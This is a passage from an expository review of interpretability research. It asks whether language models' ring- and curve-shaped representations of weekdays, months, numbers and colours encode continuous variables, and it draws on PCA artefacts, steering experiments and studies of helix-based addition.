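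A more revealing intervention sets units 2 and 8 to 0.5 each and all the others to zero. This activation contains both 20 and 80 if it is treated as a list of features, but it is 50 if it is treated as a single position given by the weighted average. The network will behave as it does at 50 if the next layer uses only that average, even though the unit centred on 50 is off. If the next layer uses the units separately, the network may respond to 20 and 80 together and not to 50.

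## Whether the curve is in the network or in the plot

Researchers studying a language model start with points in thousands of dimensions and see a curve only after reducing them to two or three. The reduction can produce a curve by itself. Statisticians, ecologists and geneticists ran into this problem long before anyone plotted a language model's representations of the days of the week.

### How a line becomes a horseshoe

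A PCA plot can show a smooth arch even when the data contain no smooth curve. This happens, for example, with 150 ordered points where each step from one point to the next is perpendicular to all the earlier steps.

PCA in effect looks for patterns, with one number per point, that survive a kind of blurring in which each number becomes a sum over all the points, weighted by their similarity. If similarity depends only on how far apart two points are in the order, blurring a wave gives a lower wave of the same length. Long waves lose the least height because their neighbouring values barely differ, so PCA ranks them first. Let *t* run from 0 at one end of the staircase to 1 at the other. Once PCA has subtracted the average, the longest wave that fits is half a cycle, cos(π*t*), and the next is a full cycle, cos(2π*t*). Since

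cos(2π*t*) = 2cos²(π*t*) − 1,

the second component is a parabola in the first. Statisticians call the resulting arch a horseshoe.

The staircase path takes an equal step in each of 149 dimensions, yet its first three components hold about 61%, 15% and 7% of its variance, or 83% together. So a high share of variance in three components is weaker evidence of a simple curve than it looks. In T-Tech's study of character counts, most of the open models comfortably exceeded 83%, but GPT-2 did not.

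Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found horseshoes in the votes of the US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of 401 members disagreed across 669 votes in 2005, and compressed the larger distances because they trusted the small ones more. They then used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. Position along them mostly agreed with published ratings of how liberal each member was, so the order was in the votes. The bend came from compressing the distances rather than from a second political dimension. If the members had lain on a line, multidimensional scaling with their exact distances would have returned that line.

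Diaconis and colleagues also correct the textbook account by showing that the arch is not exactly a parabola. When similarity falls exponentially with distance, the components are close to sin(3.67(*t* − ½)) and cos(6.39(*t* − ½)). Because 3.67 is larger than π, the first component turns back before reaching either end of the line, so the last 7% at each end curls inward.

The problem was more serious in genetics, where researchers had interpreted gradients and waves in maps of the principal components of human genetic variation as traces of particular migrations. In *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, Novembre and Stephens simulated populations that exchange migrants at a constant rate everywhere, with no special migrations. The same shapes appeared, first two perpendicular gradients and then usually a saddle and a mound.

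Their most useful example for the weekday ring is the greenish warbler, a bird whose range forms a ring around the Tibetan plateau. The two populations that meet in Siberia do not interbreed, so genetically the ring is a line with two ends, and PCA of the birds' genetic markers gave an open horseshoe. If the ring had closed genetically and the populations were evenly spaced around it, PCA would have given pairs of sines and cosines, which plot as a circle. We can therefore learn something from whether the curve closes, even when we can't infer anything from its smoothness.

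*Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) corrects for these waves by combining PCA with a model of how similarity falls with distance. Researchers could do something similar with activations by first fitting the fall in similarity and then checking what structure remains.

### Phantom oscillations

In neuroscience, *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA can return waves from data that contain none, either because the data are smooth or because the same signal appears with different shifts. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on that paper, explains that a method like PCA optimises a statistical property of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

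*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a case with shifts. Suppose every neuron gives the same bell-shaped response *z*(*t*), scaled by its own factor *a*, but researchers record the neurons in different sessions, so each response has a small time shift τ. Then

*a z*(*t* + τ) ≈ *a z*(*t*) + *a*τ *z*′(*t*).

The population would vary along a single direction if there were no shifts, but the shifts add a second principal component shaped like the slope of the bell, then others that look like faster waves. SAE entries that respond to successive stretches of a variable are also shifted bumps, so a plot of their activities will show waves however the network uses them.

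Shinn also showed that ordinary cross-validation doesn't detect phantom oscillations, because new data with the same smoothness produce the same waves.

### Choices that favour a circle

Researchers usually plot one average activation per day or month, which hides the spread of activations within each day or month. PCA then subtracts the overall mean, so the points surround the centre of the plot whether or not they form a ring. Even for seven equidistant points, which have no order, two principal components capture a third of the variance.

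Researchers also choose which components to show. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, left May out when they computed the components for their word vectors, because "may" is also a verb. For US states in Gemma 2 2B, they dropped the first component because it separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. They explain both choices, and both are reasonable, but each makes the expected shape easier to see. Choosing the data can have the same effect. For the night sky, Storan and colleagues chose four of 24 astronomy books because the word statistics in those four already correlated with the objects' true positions.

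A probe trained to output a circle is even riskier. If the seven average activations are linearly independent, weighted sums of their 4,096 numbers can map them to any seven points, so the probe could arrange the days around a perfect circle in alphabetical order. Testing it on new prompts doesn't fully solve the problem, because a probe that can tell the seven days apart will also put Tuesdays from new prompts near the point it learned for Tuesday.

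A better test would hold out a whole value. Researchers could train the probe on six days of the week and see where it puts the seventh. A held-out Tuesday should land between Monday and Wednesday if the activations form a ring, and near the centre if each day has its own perpendicular direction. The days allow only seven such tests, but with 150 character counts researchers can leave out whole ranges of consecutive counts.

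Finally, a smooth line through the averages in calendar order is not a finding, because researchers could also draw one through randomly scattered points. The line through random points would probably cross itself, though.

### How much calendar order is worth

The order of the points is better evidence than their roundness. Seven days can be arranged around a ring in 360 orders, if clockwise and anticlockwise versions count as the same, and twelve months in 19,958,400. If a researcher fixes the plot in advance, the probability of calendar order arising by chance is 1 in 360 for days and about 1 in 20 million for months.

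Searching through many plots makes the evidence for days much weaker. Five components give ten pairs, so 32 layers give 320 plots. If these were independent, random arrangements would put the days in order in at least one plot almost 60% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but a single weekday ring found this way would still prove little. The same search would find the months in order by chance only about once in 60,000 searches. The weekday ring is convincing mainly because several groups have found it in different models, and because the months also form a ring.

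Telling a ring from a horseshoe requires the angular gaps between neighbouring points as well as the calendar order, because seven points along an arch also go around the centre in order. If the week were a seven-point staircase with Monday at one end and Sunday at the other, the plot would show a gap of about 130° between them. Gupta and colleagues found no gap above 60° in Llama 3.1 8B, so the week seems to form a ring.

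### Comparing shapes and learning them

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis. Storan and colleagues did this for month vectors made from word counts. The cosine similarity between the vectors and the circles their theory predicted averaged 0.96, against 0.35 for shuffled months. The shuffled score is above zero because they rotate the vectors to fit the prediction, which raises the similarity even when the labels are shuffled. In the sky data, they searched for the best-fitting subspace and repeated the same search on the shuffled objects, which is the right way to account for the choice of components.

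Shuffling shows that the labels matter, but not which shape they form. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare rival shapes directly. For each shape, they specify the distance *d* that should separate two labels *y*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ. They then look for a linear map *W* from the activations *x* to three dimensions that minimises

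Σ (‖*W*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)‖² − *d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)²)².

For dates in a year, four of the shapes require these distances:

| Shape | 1 January to early July | 1 January to 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 | about 0 |
| Separate clusters | 1 | 1 |

The score is the mismatch, or stress, on activations not used in the fit. The semicircle roughly approximates a horseshoe, so the comparison also tests whether the year forms a closed loop.

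Tiblias and colleagues gave models short stories about three people, each with a date, duration or time of day, and a question such as who was the oldest. They found circles, lines and clusters for different quantities, and the shape could change with the question. The stress scores of candidate shapes were often close, so they repeated the comparison on many splits of the data and named a preferred shape only when it was significantly better than every alternative. Even then, the preferred shape is only the best of those they tested. If the values have nearly perpendicular directions, a linear map can fit several shapes about equally well, which might explain some of the close scores.

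Modell's Manifold Probe, from May 2026, doesn't require a shape in advance. Given activations *x* labelled with a value *z*, such as a year, it learns what to predict, a function *f*(*z*), along with the weights *w* and constant *b* of an ordinary probe, by minimising

Σ (*f*(*z*ᵢ) − *w*·*x*ᵢ − *b*)² + λ₁‖*w*‖² + λ₂∫*f*″(*z*)² d*z*.

The last two terms penalise large weights and sharply bending functions. The function must have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise *f* = 0 would be a perfect solution. Each later function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A second regression finds the direction in the activations for each function, and together the functions and directions trace out the curve.

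Modell applied this to Llama 2 7B with the titles and creators of 29,503 songs, films and books, using half for training and half for testing. In layer 16, the best-predicted function was almost the release year, but other functions also had a positive R² on the test half. After being rotated to make them easier to interpret, the first five roughly separated the decades, with R² from 0.34 to 0.44. For places in the United States, the same method found functions that picked out individual states.

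The positive scores on new titles are good evidence that the activations contain more than one straight scale for time. The shapes of the functions are weaker evidence, because smooth functions that must be uncorrelated with one another tend to look like waves, for much the same reason that the horseshoe appears. The method also assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the activation, but musical styles change over the decades, so some of these functions may be tracking genre. It also needs perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, so it can't be used on the seven weekday names unless they appear in many different prompts.

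### Circles from word statistics

A curve can also be real and have a mundane cause. Karkada and colleagues studied simple word-embedding models, which give every word one fixed vector based only on which words appear near each other. For words *i* and *j*, let *P*ᵢⱼ be how often they appear together and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ how often they would do so by chance. The score

2(*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)/(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

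is positive for words that keep company more than chance predicts. Training makes the similarity of two vectors approximate this score as well as the available dimensions allow.

In Wikipedia, the score for two months depends mostly on the time between them. January and February score about the same as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and prove that it makes the principal components of the vectors sines and cosines of the time of year. The first pair forms a circle. The later pairs go around two, three or more times a year and appear as ripples. If the score falls exponentially with time, the amplitude of the *n*th pair is proportional to

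1/√(1 + (πσ*n*)²),

where σ is larger when the score falls more slowly.

The mathematics is almost the same as for the horseshoe, but here it describes the training as well as the plot. A word-embedding model with limited dimensions keeps the strongest patterns in the table of scores and discards the rest, much as PCA does. The long waves are therefore in the vectors before anyone plots them.

The theory also covers years, which form an open curve because history doesn't repeat. The curve for word vectors has kinks at the two world wars, where the many articles about those years break the symmetry. In Gemma 2 2B, the activations for months and years broadly match the predictions, except that years ending in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have unusually similar activations. This happens because Gemma processes a year one digit at a time, which might also explain the dictionary entries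 for the last digit of a year that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama.

In the most informative experiment, Karkada and colleagues removed the evidence that should matter most, which is how often months occur together. They describe this as removing every sentence that contains two months, but they actually edited the table, setting the score for every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then made 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the deleted scores.

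The rest of the vocabulary supplies the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near December than near August, and "beach" does the opposite. Adding just ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months restored the circle, but adding number words did not. The edit changes only 144 entries, while the seasonal pattern covers a large part of the table and grows stronger with every seasonal word.

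In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory to symmetries other than moving along a line or around a circle. One of their examples is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposing two chords together, or turning both upside down in a way that swaps major and minor, hardly changes how often they occur close together. A table of these frequencies that satisfies the symmetries exactly has only 19 free numbers and captures 82% of the variation in the real table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The theory then predicts two interleaved rings, one of major chords and one of minor, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The chord vectors matched the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and a small transformer trained on chord sequences matched a similar prediction with 0.91.

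The arrangement also appears in networks that only compress their input. Karkada and colleagues report that *From data statistics to feature geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found the same cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia. Nonlinear autoencoders trained on such data learned circles by doing something close to PCA.

All these proofs concern simple embedding models, but large language models do more than embed words. In Gemma, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. Word counts may explain the initial circle, but they can't explain why later layers make it rounder.

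### If the data explain the shape

A statistical origin for the circle lets the discrete view explain why the months fall in calendar order, which it could not do before. The word-embedding models receive only separate words and counts of their neighbours. Twelve discrete features with the right correlations are enough to produce a circle, so the circle does not require the model to represent anything between January and February.

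The experiment with the deleted scores favours the encoded variable instead. If the circle only recorded how often month names appear together, deleting those scores should have removed it. Karkada and colleagues attribute its survival to a hidden variable, the time of year, that influences many words at once. On their account, the twelve months are simply the words that name its values most directly. But the hidden variable is part of their model of the text, and seasonal variation in the text doesn't prove that the network computes with a season variable.

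The view that the manifold is the feature loses some support. The number and size of the ripples depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls off in the training text. In Storan and colleagues' month vectors, the months go around a circle once a year in one plane and twice a year in another. A network could use a second plane like that to represent two values at once, as the feature-field account suggests. But the second plane arises in these vectors even though nobody trained them for that purpose, so finding one in a network is no evidence that the network needs it.

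The circle is still real even if it came from word statistics, and a network may later come to rely on it. Only interventions can show whether it does. Karkada and colleagues hope the theory will also explain the ripples in Claude's curve for the character count, but no word in the text means "42 characters into the line", so there are no neighbouring words to count. What the task requires remains the better explanation for that curve.

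## Whether anything is encoded between the points

Word statistics may explain why a model arranges the days of the week in a ring, but a curve fitted through those seven points also contains infinitely many activations that nobody has observed. Steering a model along the ring moves it through these activations, so it matters whether a point a third of the way from Monday to Tuesday represents anything.

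Gupta and colleagues set two requirements for treating such a curve as continuous. Intermediate activations must occur naturally when the model reads inputs with intermediate values, and they must have intermediate effects on what the model does next. For example, if the curve represents outdoor temperature, a text that mentions 50°F should produce an activation between those for 40°F and 60°F. If researchers put an activation there artificially, the model should describe the weather as milder than at 40°F and cooler than at 60°F.

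### Very early on Monday

Engels and colleagues noticed gaps in their plots. The activations for days clustered at the corners of a heptagon and those for months at the corners of a twelve-sided figure, with nothing between neighbouring corners. Their definition of an irreducible feature doesn't require continuity, but they thought continuity would make the circle more convincing as a representation of time.

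They therefore wrote 14 phrases, combining "very early on" and "very late on" with each of the seven days, and recorded the activations in layer 30 of 32 in Mistral 7B. They projected these activations onto the plane of the first two principal components for the plain day names. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version lay closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect.

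This result supports the first requirement, since an earlier or later time moved the activation in the right direction. It provides no evidence about the second, because the test involved no intervention. The test also lacked a control. Almost any extra words will move an activation a little, so we need to know how far words unrelated to time would move it, and how large the shifts are compared with the gaps between days.

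### Steering along the ring

Wurgaft and colleagues did intervene. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" At the last token of each prompt, they recorded the activation in layer 28 and the probability the model gave to each day as the next word. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve through the average output probabilities, after taking square roots so that ordinary distances reflect how much two distributions differ.

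They did the same for months, letters and ages, and compared distances in the activations with distances along the output curve. Distances along the activation curve matched much better than straight-line distances:

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

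The correlations show that the averages have the same order and similar spacing in both places, but not what lies between them, because the calculation uses only distances between averages. If the weekdays were evenly spaced in the same order on both rings, the correlation would be 1 even if the arcs between them encoded nothing.

The steering results are more direct evidence about the arcs. For each pair of values, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 successive points along the curve or a straight line. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted steadily from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. On straight paths it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words occasionally became more likely than any of the values. Across the four tasks, outputs on straight paths were on average 2.8 times as far from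 the model's natural outputs as those on curved paths.

This is a good reason to avoid straight paths, but weak evidence that the arcs encode anything. Between Monday and Tuesday, the model divides its probability between the two names, which a blend of two separate features would also produce. The transitions between letters were smooth too, even though nothing lies between C and D. They were also smooth when Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a five-by-five grid and let the model learn the layout from a long sequence of neighbouring words. Smooth transitions therefore can't establish that a variable is continuous.

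### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues steered around the weekday ring much earlier in the network and got a different result. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the central measurements on Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They put each of the seven days into 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and fitted the same kind of spline through the average activations at the day's token. They then moved that token's activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect at the end of the sentence.

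Equal steps hardly changed the output near each day but changed it much more between days, so a plot of the accumulated change looks like a staircase.

Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, a table showing how much a tiny change in each number of the layer-2 activation changes each number of the layer-28 activation. Earlier studies had found that natural activations tend to sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect, separated by steep boundaries. A continuous ring should have low sensitivity all the way round. The researchers instead found seven minima in sensitivity, one at each day. These extended beyond the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

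The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. This table shows how many times more sensitive each model is between the days than at them, for points on the ring:

| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The overall sensitivity underlying the wheel-shaped map varies by only 12% in Llama and hardly at all in GPT-2 XL. The large contrast for movement along the ring, which is the movement in dispute, is the stronger evidence.

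The steps could also come from the output vocabulary, which has names for seven days and none for anything in between. To reduce this risk, Gupta and colleagues chose sentences that a day name would rarely follow. In these sentences, day names receive about 2% of the next-word probability, compared with 74% at the answer to one of the arithmetic questions. Steering still changed the day names' scores a great deal. When the researchers removed all 14 day-name tokens from the output (each name with and without a leading space), the effect shrank substantially but kept its seven peaks, so the day names don't explain its shape. The words that followed the sevenfold pattern most closely had nothing to do with weekdays.

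Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of the plateaus is unclear, and that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate natural activations. The high sensitivity between days could also be specific to the spline, since a different curve through the same seven points might avoid the steep regions. They reply that this would be a reason for caution, because researchers who steer along manifolds use splines of this kind.

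### Why early and late steering differ

Layer 28 is so close to the end of Llama that a gradual change in the activation there carries through almost directly as a gradual change in the output. After steering at layer 2, nearly the whole network still processes the activation, and each layer can shrink some differences and enlarge others.

A small calculation shows how quickly this can produce steps. Suppose a point lies a fraction *x* of the way from Monday to Tuesday, and that each layer moves it to

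3*x*² − 2*x*³,

which pulls it slightly towards the nearer day. A point at 0.3 moves only to 0.22 after one layer, but four layers bring it below 0.01, almost exactly to Monday. Points at 0.45 and 0.55, on either side of the boundary, end up at 0.26 and 0.74. The formula is invented, but the measurements in Llama follow the same pattern. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 and watched layers 3 to 31, the contrast between days and arcs became more pronounced with depth.

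The two studies also steered different things. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activation at the end of the question, just before the model names the answer, while Gupta and colleagues changed the day mentioned in the text. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on the arithmetic questions, steering the starting day at layer 2 again gave steps, but steering the answer at layer 28 gave a smooth change. Steering at the answer position failed before layer 18, presumably because the model hadn't worked out the answer yet.

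This doesn't prove that the activation at layer 2 is discrete, because the network could hold a graded value there and round it later. But if it always rounds the value, the points between days have no intermediate effects, and the ring still fails the second requirement. A more serious limitation is that a value finer than the day wouldn't help the model with a sentence like "On Monday, she missed her train." The test needs sentences in which one would matter.

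### Looking for something between the days

Time of day is the obvious candidate for what might be encoded between the weekday points. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days, and read the activation at the day's token. The first principal component tracked the time of day almost perfectly, while the weekday ring lay in the plane of the second and third. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation among the averages for different hours lay outside that plane.

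The remaining 0.2% has the direction that Engels and colleagues reported, with early times shifted towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But no shift was larger than 6.3°, and neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If 24 hours were spread evenly across the gap between two days, 6.3° would correspond to only about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size, so the shifts may not represent time.

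The researchers got a clearer answer by intervening on the model's activations. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", calculated the average hour the model predicted, and then moved the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. If the arc between days encoded the time, moving halfway should change the prediction by about 12 hours. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes). The researchers also moved the activation by the same distance in the direction that separates late times from early ones, after removing that direction's component along the ring. This made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way they moved it. The model therefore represents the time of day at that token, but not by a position on the ring.

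A point between two days might also encode uncertainty, meaning that either day is possible. The main test used 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", covering every pair of days and five degrees of preference. On the heptagon, an even mixture of Monday and Wednesday would point at Tuesday. The activations instead stayed near the spokes of the two days in the sentence. As the preference became more even, they moved inwards along one of the spokes, and at an even split they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence ruled one day out.

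This pattern fits the discrete view, in which each day has a direction and a strength, and the strength here seems to reflect confidence. The wording isn't ideal, because a flight that leaves "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" leaves on both days, so the phrase need not express doubt. However, Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern with percentages, odds and either/or phrases. The evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, the pairs that matter most for the arcs, because their spokes are too close together for the two groups to separate cleanly.

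Finally, they checked whether anything else filled the gaps, using 32,799 excerpts of web text that each end in the name of a day. At first the gaps looked full, because activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. The earlier text mostly shifted all seven activations by the same amount in the same direction. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and left seven separate clusters. If time of day were encoded around the ring, the subtraction would not have removed it, because turning the ring moves Monday and Thursday in different directions.

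In the uncorrected plot, activations from ordinary text fall between the days, but only because their context has moved them there. They don't satisfy the first requirement, because showing continuity requires intermediate activations that come from intermediate values. On the present evidence, the weekday ring in Llama meets neither requirement.

### Variables that have values in between

Gupta and colleagues point out that intermediate values are least expected for a variable like the weekday. The mean of a list of numbers, by contrast, can take any value, so researchers can easily test intermediate values by writing lists with the means they want and recording the model's activations. Sarfati and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B infers the mean and spread of a long list, and that its activations follow a smooth curve as either one varies.

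For the second requirement, Sarfati and colleagues steered activations from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700, with a standard deviation of 100 at both ends. Along the straight path, the predicted standard deviation was well above 100 when the predicted mean reached 500. Along a spline through the averages, it stayed much closer to 100.

This test is more informative than the one with weekdays, because here a blend and an intermediate value lead to different outputs. An equal blend of the two end distributions has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is

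√(100² + 200²) ≈ 224,

and it makes numbers near 300 and 700 much likelier than numbers near 500. A real intermediate value does the reverse. The steered predictions on the spline stayed close to a single normal distribution, so the points along the curve behaved like means in their own right.

The case meets both requirements, with one large reservation. Sarfati and colleagues steered the model at the last layer, where no later computation could have rounded the value. The result shows that the model can express a belief anywhere along the curve, but leaves open whether earlier layers compute with such values. Interpolation can also fail when the variable is continuous. The researchers tried to predict the activation for a new combination of mean and spread by adding a step along one curve to a step along the other, and the predictions did not match the real activations.

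Wurgaft and colleagues provide a cleaner case from outside language. They trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car that has to build up speed to leave a valley. The car's position is continuous, and ordinary runs produce activations all along its range. When they moved the activation along the fitted curve, the network's output frames showed the car climbing the hill smoothly. When they moved it along a straight path, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances in the activations and in the outputs, but this adds little because for this task they calculated the outputs from distances between activations. The frames meet both requirements in a network with only one thing to learn. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count also meets them, in steps of one character, since intermediate counts occur in every line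 and substituting one count for another changes where the model breaks the line.

Temperature, age and colour are harder to judge. Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for 150 temperatures in Fahrenheit, 99 ages and about 900 colours written as six-character hex codes. With so many values, natural activations cover most of each range. They sorted the values into five to ten groups, averaged the activations in each group, and steered from one average to the next. The model's preferred description of the weather changed smoothly from "freezing" through "chilly" and "warm" to "burning", and the words for age and colour also changed gradually.

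The intermediate words suggest intermediate effects, because "chilly" describes a temperature between "cold" and "nice", whereas no word describes a day between Wednesday and Thursday. But the path went through the averages of groups that were themselves chilly or warm, so the order of the words is weaker evidence than it seems about the points between those averages. The same procedure also gave smooth changes between Wednesday and Thursday. Steering a temperature at layer 2 and looking for plateaus would be a fairer comparison with the weekday ring.

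Images give the finest coverage of any of these variables. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed three open vision-language models simple coloured shapes in 100 hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel, and averaged each model's activations for each hue. The averages formed a closed curve without a spline to fill large gaps. They were unevenly spaced, with the hues that English speakers call green close together, so the curve is continuous but also partly sorted into the colour categories of ordinary language.

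Positions on this curve are related to behaviour. The researchers asked the models which of several coloured squares was most similar to a target colour. Similarity between the activations predicted how confident a model was in its choice, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on the colour wheel. Both measures predicted the choice about equally well. The link between intermediate hues and behaviour is still only a correlation, because Savietto and colleagues steered the models only towards six named colours, for example making a model describe a red rose as blue, and didn't try the hues in between.

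## Whether later computation uses the curve

A model can compute with the weekday ring even if nothing lies between Monday and Tuesday. To work out "two days from Monday", a network could rotate the ring by two sevenths of a circle, about 103°. The same rotation takes Tuesday to Thursday and Saturday to Monday, because the points are evenly spaced in calendar order. The network could instead use the equivalent of a 49-entry table, with one entry for each combination of starting day and number of days from one to seven. The table would work equally well with the points in any order, as long as the network could tell them apart.

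This difference suggests counting activations as encoding a variable, for a given computation, if the later steps depend on relations among its values, such as which comes next or which is larger, and not only on which value is present. If only which value is present matters, the activations are labels for that computation. Translating "Monday" into French, for example, needs only a label. The same activations could be labels for one computation and encode a variable for another.

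Being able to decode a value is a weaker condition. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the example of a helix,

φ(*t*) = (*t*, cos *t*, sin *t*).

A later layer could use only the first coordinate, from which a probe can read *t* exactly, and treat the helix as a line. It could also use only the other two and treat it as a circle. Neither the probe nor a plot shows which coordinates the layer uses.

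### Two numbers in place of an activation

Engels and colleagues tested the weekday ring with 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is", and the month ring with 144 similar ones. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2's activations contain both rings, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

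They then changed the day in the middle of a run. They trained a probe to map the first five principal components of the activation at the day's token to the day's point on an ideal heptagon. To turn Monday into Friday, they set the probe's two coordinates to Friday's ideal point and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. Only those two coordinates then identified the day at that token, and their values came from the formula for a heptagon rather than from a real prompt about Friday.

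In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, setting these two numbers changed the answer almost as much as copying in a whole activation from another run. This usually worked better than copying the first five components and leaving the rest of the activation alone, perhaps because the rest contained other traces of the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

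Intervening on the ring they found by clustering SAE entries also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the intervention based on principal components put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 2.58 in the model's raw scores, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. Using the plane from the SAE gave 2.01, or about 7 to 1. When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave 2.32, but the probe based on principal components had no effect. This suggests that the SAE found something more stable than the fitted probe did.

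Finally, they tried points away from the ring, at 100 angles and from the centre out to twice the normal radius, and recorded which day Mistral favoured for each. They concluded that the model treats the angle as encoding the day.

### What a swap leaves open

These experiments show that the model uses the day stored in the ring's plane, which a probe alone couldn't show. But they don't show that it uses the arrangement of the days. Suppose seven neurons each read along one day's direction, and the largest reading selects a row in a table of answers. Replacing Monday's point with Friday's would then select Friday's row, and the answer would change as it would if the network rotated the ring. Both methods would give the same result for every swap between days.

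The points away from the ring don't settle the matter either. Which of the seven readings is largest depends only on the angle, so the table would also divide the plane into seven wedges and ignore distance from the centre. A gradual change in the answers at intermediate angles might have helped, but Gupta and colleagues found steps when steering between days, and these fit the table at least as well.

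To distinguish a variable from a set of labels, researchers have to look at how the network gets from the starting day to the answer. A network that adds should produce a sum at some intermediate step, and it should not need a separate component for every pair of inputs.

### Addition on a helix

Ordinary addition gives researchers many more pairs to test. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three open models, GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the activation for a number *a* contains a part that grows roughly in proportion to *a* and other parts that repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. They therefore modelled it as a weighted combination of nine numbers: *a* itself, and

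cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each sine and cosine pair, called a Fourier feature, places the number on a circle. On the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a point. A line together with one circle makes an ordinary helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix.

They propose that the models add by combining angles, as one might add hours on a clock face. For two angles α and β,

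cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

Take 6 + 8 on the circle with period 10, where each step is 36°. The number 6 is at 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59. The number 8 is at 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The formulas give

cosine: (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81,

sine: (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59.

This point is at 144°, or four steps, so the last digit is 4. On the circle with period 100, the same calculation gives 21.6° + 28.8° = 50.4°, which is 14. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 14 into 13 or 15. The circle with period 10 rules these out, but 14 and 24 share the same point on it, so the model benefits from having both circles.

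Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by running a prompt with the wrong first number, inserting an activation for the right one, and measuring how much the raw score of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, the real activation raised the score by 8.34. An activation built from the nine-number helix raised it by 7.21, one built from nine principal components by 6.13, and one built from a polynomial in *a* by 3.09. Removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, which shows that the formula can't fit any arbitrary arrangement of the numbers.

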